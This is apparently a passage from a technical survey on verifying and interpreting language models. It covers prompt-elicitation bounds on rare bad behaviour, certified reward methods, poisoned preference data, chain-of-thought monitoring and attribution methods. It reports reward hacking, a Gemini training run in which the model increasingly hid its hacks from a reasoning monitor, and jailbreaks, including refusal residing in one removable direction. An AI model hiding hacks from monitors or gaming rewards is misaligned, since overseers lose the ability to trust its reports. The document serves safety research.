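The prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋. Each one typically multiplies the odds that the text comes from the bad part by about e to the power D. If w is one in a million and D is 5, the bad part's share is about 2 percent after two sentences, 77 percent after three and 99.8 percent after four. The prompt length needed depends on the logarithm of w, so making the behaviour rarer helps only a little. The reward gap of 5 in the earlier example made an answer about 150 times rarer. The same reduction in w would force the attacker to add one sentence.

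Other safeguards have similarly limited effects in this model. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the prompt an attacker needs in proportion to the system prompt's length. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds log(n)/D sentences to the attacker's prompt, or less than one sentence for a hundred answers when D is 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

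Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to express the negative side of "agreeableness", then prompted the original chat model with sentences from the copy. A curve fitted to the first three sentences predicted that the original model's behaviour would turn negative after about three, which is roughly when it did. An aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. For the model without RLHF, the estimate of D was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

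The main objection is that the paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but the theorem applies only if the model has a component that stays bad after every prompt. If a model gave a certain bad answer 6.7 times in a million whatever the prompt, it would have no such component for that answer, and no prompt could make the answer more likely. Training that teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, like the self-distillation method in the previous section, may break up a persistent bad component. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a language model into components is one way of modelling it, and that others still have to investigate how well the split fits real models. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a substitute for a component of the original.

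The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights, without the safeguards around it. The prompts it constructs are several sentences of openly bad text, which a guardrail classifier might catch. VALID, the method for keeping a chatbot on topic, limits the probability of each off-topic answer for every prompt. The two results are compatible because VALID rejects answers after the model has written them, so the complete system doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions. For a model on its own, the theorem is still a good reason not to assume that a bound on rare answers for the tested prompts also holds for prompts an attacker chooses.

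### Certifying a controller's reward

Researchers have proved lower bounds on reward in another branch of reinforcement learning, where the policy is a controller that reads sensors. The attacker can alter the readings by a limited amount but can't change the machine's actual state. A certificate guarantees a minimum return (the total reward over a run) under any such attack. CARRL, a method from 2020, computes a lower bound on each action's value over all states near the observed one, then takes the action with the highest bound.

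Later methods use randomized smoothing and add normally distributed noise to the readings. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that a small shift barely changes such a noisy reading. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts the first reading by at most ε, the probability of any event changes by at most

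2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1.

Suppose the return always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9 without an attack. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, probabilities change by at most 0.197, so the average return under attack is at least 0.70. In practice, the average without an attack is estimated from sampled runs, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. Li and colleagues use 99 percent and assume that the attacker alters only the first reading. They also extend the method to objectives that penalise variation in the return. In tests that included a simulated moon landing, training the controller to avoid risk generally raised the certified minimum, especially against larger perturbations, but too much caution lowered it again.

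These certificates take the reward function as given. This is reasonable for a simulated landing, because the designers define what counts as a good landing. For a chat model, the same certificate would guarantee that the reward model's score stays high when the input's embeddings change slightly. The policy that writes long wrong answers could also earn this certificate.

### Certifying the direction of an update

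Ono and colleagues certify a narrower property, whether a small error in the reward model could reverse a training step. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, usually eight. The advantage A of an answer is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign of A pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

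A reward model usually computes its score in a last layer as w · h + b, where h is the vector that the rest of the network produces for the answer. Let h̄ be the group's average vector. If the weights w change by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄), which is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖h − h̄‖ in size. The smallest change in w that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

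This is the certified radius of the answer's sign. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by

ρ = 1 − ε/Δ,

where ε is the size of error to guard against. For example, an answer with an advantage of 0.2 whose vector lies at a distance of 4 from the average has a radius of 0.2/4 = 0.05. With an error budget of 0.01, its weight is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8, so it enters the update with an advantage of 0.16. If the radius is smaller than ε, the weight is negative and the update goes the other way. SignCert-PO sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10 and 50 percent in the tests, falls into this group.

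The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The general instructions come from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The fourth column gives the best result among three other methods for limiting reward hacking.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | Best of three others | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
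| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and added almost no computing time. On general instructions, the standard method left both models worse than before reinforcement learning, and SignCert-PO avoided this. Its advantage was largest where the reward model was small or was trained on few comparisons. For Pythia 1B, it also came first under a different judge, Gemma-3-27B, with 43.7 percent compared with 13.3 percent for the standard method.

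Ono and colleagues made the tests easier than real use by choosing every method's settings with the gold model's scores, which a developer working with real human preferences would not have. SignCert-PO also still needs the KL penalty. With a very small penalty (β = 0.001), the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

Much of SignCert-PO's gain comes from giving less weight to answers whose advantage is close to zero. A variant that weights answers only by the size of their advantage, ignoring the distance ‖h − h̄‖, reached 54.3 percent on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0 percent for the full method.

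The certificate covers only errors in the last layer. Errors in earlier layers also change h, so a smaller total change can flip the sign. To a first approximation, the radius for the whole network is |A| divided by the length of the advantage's gradient over all the parameters. In the example, the last layer contributes 4 to that length. If the other layers contribute 3, the total is √(4² + 3²) = 5 and the radius shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04. If they contribute 30, the radius shrinks to about 0.007. This is below the error budget of 0.01, so an error within the budget could reverse an update that the method treats as safe.

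Calculating the full gradient for every answer took too much memory, so Ono and colleagues tested the shortcut by adding random noise to all the reward model's parameters. Answers with a larger last-layer radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The last-layer radius is therefore a useful guide to which answers are fragile, but it is not a guarantee for the whole network.

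Even a radius for the whole network would show only that nearby reward models agree on the sign, and they can all be wrong. For example, a strong preference for long answers, learned from thousands of comparisons, could have a large radius. The certificate also applies to only one answer in one training step, so it doesn't bound how often the finished policy behaves badly.

### Corrupted comparisons

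Errors can also enter through the preference data, such as when a careless or malicious rater picks the worse answer. Neither kind of certificate covers such errors, because one limits changes to sensor readings and the other to the reward model's weights. To use SignCert-PO's radius here, a developer would need to know how far a given number of false comparisons can move those weights.

When many people compare the same two answers, the effect of reversed votes is easy to calculate. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer answer A. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when A's reward is log(90/10), or 2.2, above B's. An attacker who reverses ten of the votes for A lowers the gap to 1.4, and A stays ahead until the attacker has reversed 40. In practice, datasets rarely have so many votes for each pair. The smallest dataset that Ono and colleagues used has 116,000 comparisons, one for each prompt,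 so a single false label reverses the only direct evidence about its pair. The reward model can correct it only by generalising from other prompts.

Splitting the data can provide a guarantee against false comparisons, as researchers have shown for image classifiers. A fixed rule assigns each comparison to one of 101 groups, and the developer trains a separate reward model on each group. The models vote on which of two answers is better. A false comparison affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 80 to 21, reversing it would take at least 30 false comparisons.

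However, 29 is only 0.025 percent of a dataset of 116,000 comparisons. Each reward model would learn from about 1,150 comparisons, and reward models trained on little data are the easiest to hack. The guarantee would also cover only one vote about one pair of answers. A policy trains on millions of such judgements, and a few changed votes early on could alter which answers it writes later.

### A penalty on written reasoning

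Developers can also detect reward hacking by monitoring a model's written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that GPT-4o, an older model, could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. This worked far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward also produced more capable and better-aligned models, as long as training didn't optimise strongly against it.

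*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how, when Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

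If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model mention them less. An oracle that searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

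## What do explanation methods built for earlier networks show about a transformer?

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss any shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. Explanation methods analyze the network's internal numbers instead. The oldest methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, and researchers developed many of them on image classifiers. Attention causes problems for these methods because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

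### Scoring the inputs

Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For text, the inputs are the coordinates of the word vectors, and the method combines their scores into one score per word. An input can score zero even when it affects the output. In the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the output at x = 0.5 is 1, but the gradient is 0 because y stays at 1 for every positive x. Changing x to −1 would reduce y to 0.

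Gradient times input scores each input by multiplying its gradient by its value. The scores add up to the output for a weighted sum, but not for a product. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). The gradient there is (3, 2), so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12. The dot product of a query and a key is a sum of such products, so its scores also add up to twice its value.

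*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, 3α), where the gradient is (3α, 2α). The average gradient is (1.5, 1), so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. They add up to 6, as they should. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that, for any differentiable f, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

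The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 3), only x₁ changes along the line, so x₁ gets all 6 points. The scores also don't show how the inputs combine. The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ gets the same scores of 3 and 3 from a zero baseline, but if x₂ dropped to 0, this function would fall to 3 and the product to 0. The 2017 paper acknowledges that it doesn't address interactions between inputs. There are also counterexamples to its claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later identified sets of properties that only integrated gradients has.

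Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers f by 6, so removing inputs one at a time again assigns 6 to each. SHAP (2017) approximates the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If x₁ is added first, it contributes nothing because x₂ is still 0. If it is added second, it contributes 6, so its average is 3, as is x₂'s. A 20-word prompt has about a million subsets of words, so computing exact values quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer.

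LIME (2016) fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to a network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Suppose the output is the product x₁x₂, which is 6 when both inputs are present and 0 when either is set to zero. If all four combinations count equally, the best fit gives each input a weight of 3 but is off by 1.5 on every combination, because no weighted sum can reproduce the product.

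Removing words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of input changes within a tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, scores from masking words are faithful only if the model was trained on masked text.

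### Explanations that ignore the network

An explanation can look convincing but depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and checked whether the explanations changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the explanations with those for normally trained networks.

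Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same picture whatever the weights were. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signed scores were almost uncorrelated with the original ones.

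*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text classifiers. Passing is a minimal requirement, because it shows only that an explanation depends on the weights.

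*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a system that turns attribution scores into sentences. For integrated gradients, 56 of 61 statements matched the scores, so the sentences describe the scores well, but the scores could still misrepresent the model.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. The weights look like an explanation because they are positive, add up to 1 and set each position's share of an average. The paper mainly tested BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that didn't combine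 information from different words before the attention layer.

They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. This is possible because each position's vector can already contain information from the whole text. If two positions hold the same vector, dividing the weight between them differently doesn't change the output.

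Jain and Wallace want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for a prediction. They also assume it should be exclusive, so that a very different account can't fit equally well. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reject exclusivity for some senses of "explanation". They also object that Jain and Wallace's substitute attention weights didn't come from any trained model, so they trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the new attention patterns differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had.

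Wiegreffe and Pinter next gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. They conclude that attention can still offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person, but that their results are a reason for caution about treating it as the only faithful one.

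Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested how useful attention is to people as an explanation. They chose tasks where attention agreed well with other importance scores, but their experiments on human trust still led them to conclude that attention doesn't work as an explanation. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate over attention as an explanation is unlikely to end soon.

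The two 2019 studies didn't test transformers, where the problem is probably worse because each layer mixes information between positions. A high weight on a position in layer 20 is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word at that position.

### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from a network's internal vectors. Researchers used probes on the layers of image classifiers before applying them to chat models. One simple version finds a direction p by averaging the vectors of examples with the concept, subtracting the average of those without it, and scaling the result to length 1. If the averages are (4, 1) and (0, 1), p is (1, 0).

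An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, a researcher can remove the probe's direction p by replacing each vector h with h − (p · h)p. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model probably doesn't depend on that direction. A probe can also fail on new kinds of data, which would show that it learned something other than the intended concept.

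Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this second kind in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, a tuned chat model, and tested them on new data that included two jailbreaks absent from training. Linear probes were nearly perfect. They labeled a disguised request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked, so a probe can detect a harmful request from the model's vectors even when the model doesn't refuse it.

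Activation patching tests whether a component has a causal effect on a network's output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the component's values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. This resembles switching off units in an image classifier, except that the replacement values come from a real input. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the method to reward models, using pairs of better and worse answers. Copying values from the worse answer into the run on the better one tests whether a component is necessary for the high score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

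The two tests can disagree. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and a and b are both 1 in the run with the better answer and both 0 in the run with the worse one. Replacing a with 0 in the better run leaves the output at 1, so a looks unimportant. Replacing a with 1 in the worse run raises the output from 0 to 1, so a looks important. Patching can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no real text produces, so Nadaf's software flags patched vectors that lie unusually far from normal ones.

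Nadaf compared patching with attribution on two open 8-billion-parameter reward models. A reward model's score is w · h + b, and h is a sum of contributions from all the layers, so each layer's share of the score can be calculated exactly. For one pair of answers judged on helpfulness, the last feed-forward layer of the Skywork model contributed the most, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward layer changed the score by 30 points. Across all components, the rank correlation between attribution and patching averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for the other.

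The evidence is thin, because Nadaf tested only one pair of answers for each of three categories. The effect of the first layer is also hard to interpret, since replacing its output at every position changes much of the information about the text that later layers receive. Still, an exact share of the score isn't the same as a causal effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labeled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds an internal vector x from a few entries in a large list of directions:

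x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Each direction d is called a feature, and most of the activations z are zero for any given input. Standard training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations. For example, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) equals either 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Training favours using the third direction alone because the penalty is then 2λ, compared with 2.8λ for the first two.

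Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, much as they once studied neurons in image classifiers through the images that activated them most. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance in the vectors. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

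Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with directions that had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, which still leaves room for learning. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 when used to edit facts, while normal SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. With fixed random directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

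Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to a single direction that holds most of the variance in the model's vectors and that each SAE rebuilds from a different set of features. This direction also makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. In Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

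Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Across all features, however, the share stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so much of an SAE's feature list still depends on the training run.

On practical tasks, simpler methods have often done better than SAEs. In the harmful-request test by Smith and colleagues, a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it but did clearly worse than linear probes on the new data. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. Adding the SAE probes to a set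 of standard probes did not consistently improve results.

The main reply, in *Position* (2025), is that these tests measure how well SAEs detect known concepts, while their strength is finding unknown ones. Smith and colleagues, for example, quickly discovered from SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. They think they could have found this without SAEs, given more time. The reply is reasonable, but it means that SAEs supply hypotheses that other methods then have to test.

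### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps between input and output for one prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers first replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing a vector. They then freeze the attention weights and other nonlinear steps at their values for the prompt. This makes the model linear around that input, so one feature's effect on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. Researchers then drop the weak connections, and human experts interpret the rest.

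This calculation is closely related to gradient times input. Freezing attention avoids the double counting, but the graph then shows what the model passed between positions and not why it attended to those positions. In the toy product, if x₁ is an attention weight of 2 (real ones never exceed 1) and x₂ is a value of 3, freezing x₁ assigns all 6 points to x₂.

A graph also describes the replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it need testing on the original model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a study of whether language models plan rhymes. The study required in advance that a feature for a planned word predict the word before the model writes it, and that changing the feature affect the word. In the ELIA tests, changing features identified in a graph affected the output much more than changing random features did.

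The graphs are also hard to interpret. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed 57 language model failures on instructions, code and mathematics, and found that no single structural property of the graphs separated the failures into clear types. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work relied on people's ad hoc readings of each feature. Their system groups the features and writes and scores the descriptions automatically.

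### What researchers have found in tuned models

Arora and colleagues applied this system to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that produced harmful advice. Changing them steered the model's behaviour. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. If a behaviour that tuning is meant to instil depends on so little of the network, someone with access to the weights may be able to remove it easily.

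Researchers know less about how preference tuning produces such changes. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) cites work arguing that the size and sparsity of the weight changes aren't enough to explain the effects of reinforcement learning. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) studies how this training reorganises the computation behind a preference. In the Google DeepMind tests, SAEs detected harmful requests better after further training on conversations with the tuned model. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that some relevant features appear mainly in chat.

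Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. On mathematics problems, an older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Some models' scores also depended on the correct answer's position in a list.

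For each of these biases, Fein and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe to find a direction, then removed it from the vector that the reward model scores. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases in all five models and the position bias in three. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

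The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The table covers questions that each reward model got right when the user made no suggestion.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
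| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Removing a direction for agreement couldn't lower the values in the first column without also lowering those in the second or causing other problems. Nadaf found the opposite bias, a strong penalty for sycophancy, in an earlier Skywork model and one other model. That test used only two pairs of answers, so the results of Fein and colleagues are more reliable.

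SAEs can also help correct reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that formatting cues are concentrated in early-layer features, and suppresses them without retraining. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an SAE into the reward model so that each score traces back to a few features. But fixing one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when developers correct for length, a policy may collect reward through sycophancy or expressed confidence instead.

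### Why this is evidence and not a certificate

If a reward model's score is w · h + b, removing the component of h along a direction p guarantees that moving h along p can't change the score. Suppose w = (1, 2), b = 0 and p = (1, 0), and a longer answer moves h from (3, 2) to (5, 2). The score originally rises from 7 to 9, but after the removal it is 4 for both answers. If the extra length also moves the second coordinate to 2.5, however, the corrected score still rises from 4 to 5. The method doesn't limit such effects, so the guarantee covers movement along p but not every effect of answer length.

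The other methods leave similar gaps. Scores of 3 and 3 for the product at (2, 3) don't limit its value at (3, 4), which is 12. Patching covers only the input pairs someone tried, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. A probe's detection rate could at best support a statistical certificate, which wouldn't cover an attacker's prompts.

An explanation in terms of features also omits whatever the features fail to reconstruct. In tests by Delisle and Tan, standard SAEs missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. To turn such an explanation into a certificate, a verifier would have to bound the effect of everything omitted, for every input in the specification. Researchers attempt this for small models with proofs built on circuits.

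## Can understanding a model's mechanism make a proof about it shorter?

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This requires no knowledge of how the model works, but there are usually far too many inputs to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using an explanation of a model's circuits to cover many inputs with one calculation, and calls the result a compact proof.

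A compact proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a particular calculation on the weights never returns a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The other is a record of that calculation for one trained model. The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. A wrong explanation of the model's mechanism lowers the accuracy that can be proved, often so much that the result isn't useful, but the proof remains valid because the theorem holds for any weights.

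### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single attention operation and no feed-forward layer. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

Three parts of the model contribute to its answer. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how each number that receives attention changes the output scores. A direct path carries the last number to the output without passing through attention.

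The weights show that the model uses a simple method, attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by 3.4. The OV circuit does the copying, giving a number that receives full attention an output score about 21.7 higher, on average, than any other number. The direct path has little effect, typically contributing about 2.5.

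If the sequence contains 40, 39, 20 and 10, these average figures give 40 about 77 percent of the attention and 39 about 23 percent, so 40 leads by (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or about 12 points. If the sequence contains 40 and three copies of 39, the copies together get 47 percent of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. A contribution of 2.5 from the direct path could then change the answer, so a proof has to account for the direct path even though it rarely matters.

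### Trading accuracy for length

The table shows the average accuracy that different proofs guarantee for the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (every sequence) | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which is 64 here. The proof relies on the model having only one attention layer. Suppose the sequence is 5, 12, 40, 25, and ignore the effect of position. Multiplying the lead of 40 over a wrong answer by the softmax denominator gives a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. The total for 5, 12, 40, 25 is therefore the average of the totals for 5, 5, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. If the model gets both of these simpler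 sequences right, it must get the original right.

The proof therefore only needs to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three numbers. To account for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order. It also counts a sequence as a failure if any of the simpler sequences that stand in for it fails, even if the model gets the original right. These two simplifications lower the proved accuracy.

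The sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it bounds parts of the calculation separately. Suppose one part contributes 5 points when some token y is 0, and 1 point when y is 1. Another part contributes 0 or 4 points in the same two cases, give or take 0.5 depending on a third token. The total is never below 4.5, but adding the separate minimums, 1 and −0.5, gives a bound of only 0.5, because those minimums occur at different values of y. The refinement in the table moves the averages, 0 and 4, into the first part before taking the minimums, which gives the exact answer of 4.5 in this example. In the experiment, the refinement doubled the proved accuracy.

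For this task, random testing would give a higher accuracy figure than either short proof. Testing 299 random sequences, as in the earlier example, would probably reveal no errors, which would establish an accuracy above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. The proofs guarantee a lower accuracy, but with certainty. Like a random test, they cover average accuracy, not accuracy on sequences an attacker chooses.

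### Assuming the worst about the rest

Every explanation of a model leaves some parts of it unexplained. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace those parts with zeros or averages and see how well the model still works. In a proof, they have to assume that those parts take whatever values reduce its performance the most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

Small errors add up quickly when a proof assumes the worst about how they combine. If 1,000 independent errors are each plus or minus 0.01, their total is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the QK circuit, a product of several matrices. Its strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a very simple approximation of the whole product is accurate. But when they approximated the matrices one at a time and assumed the worst case, the error bound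 was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to be useful. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network.

This strictness makes a compact proof a demanding test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got higher bounds for models that fitted their explanation of the QK circuit more closely. They could not much shorten the part of the proof that covers the OV circuit, and they also lacked a detailed account of how that circuit copies.

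Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, and there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third, in which the network treats all pairs alike because of a symmetry in its weights. If a network followed this explanation perfectly, checking one pair would be enough to verify them all. In their proof, they check this idealised network, then bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's.

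The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the expected neurons were missing. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which groups rearrangements that a neuron treats alike, guaranteed nothing for any network.

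Less formal tests had not exposed this weakness. The earlier paper altered parts of a network and measured the effects. When Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before. However, a failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the earlier explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

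### Adding a feed-forward layer

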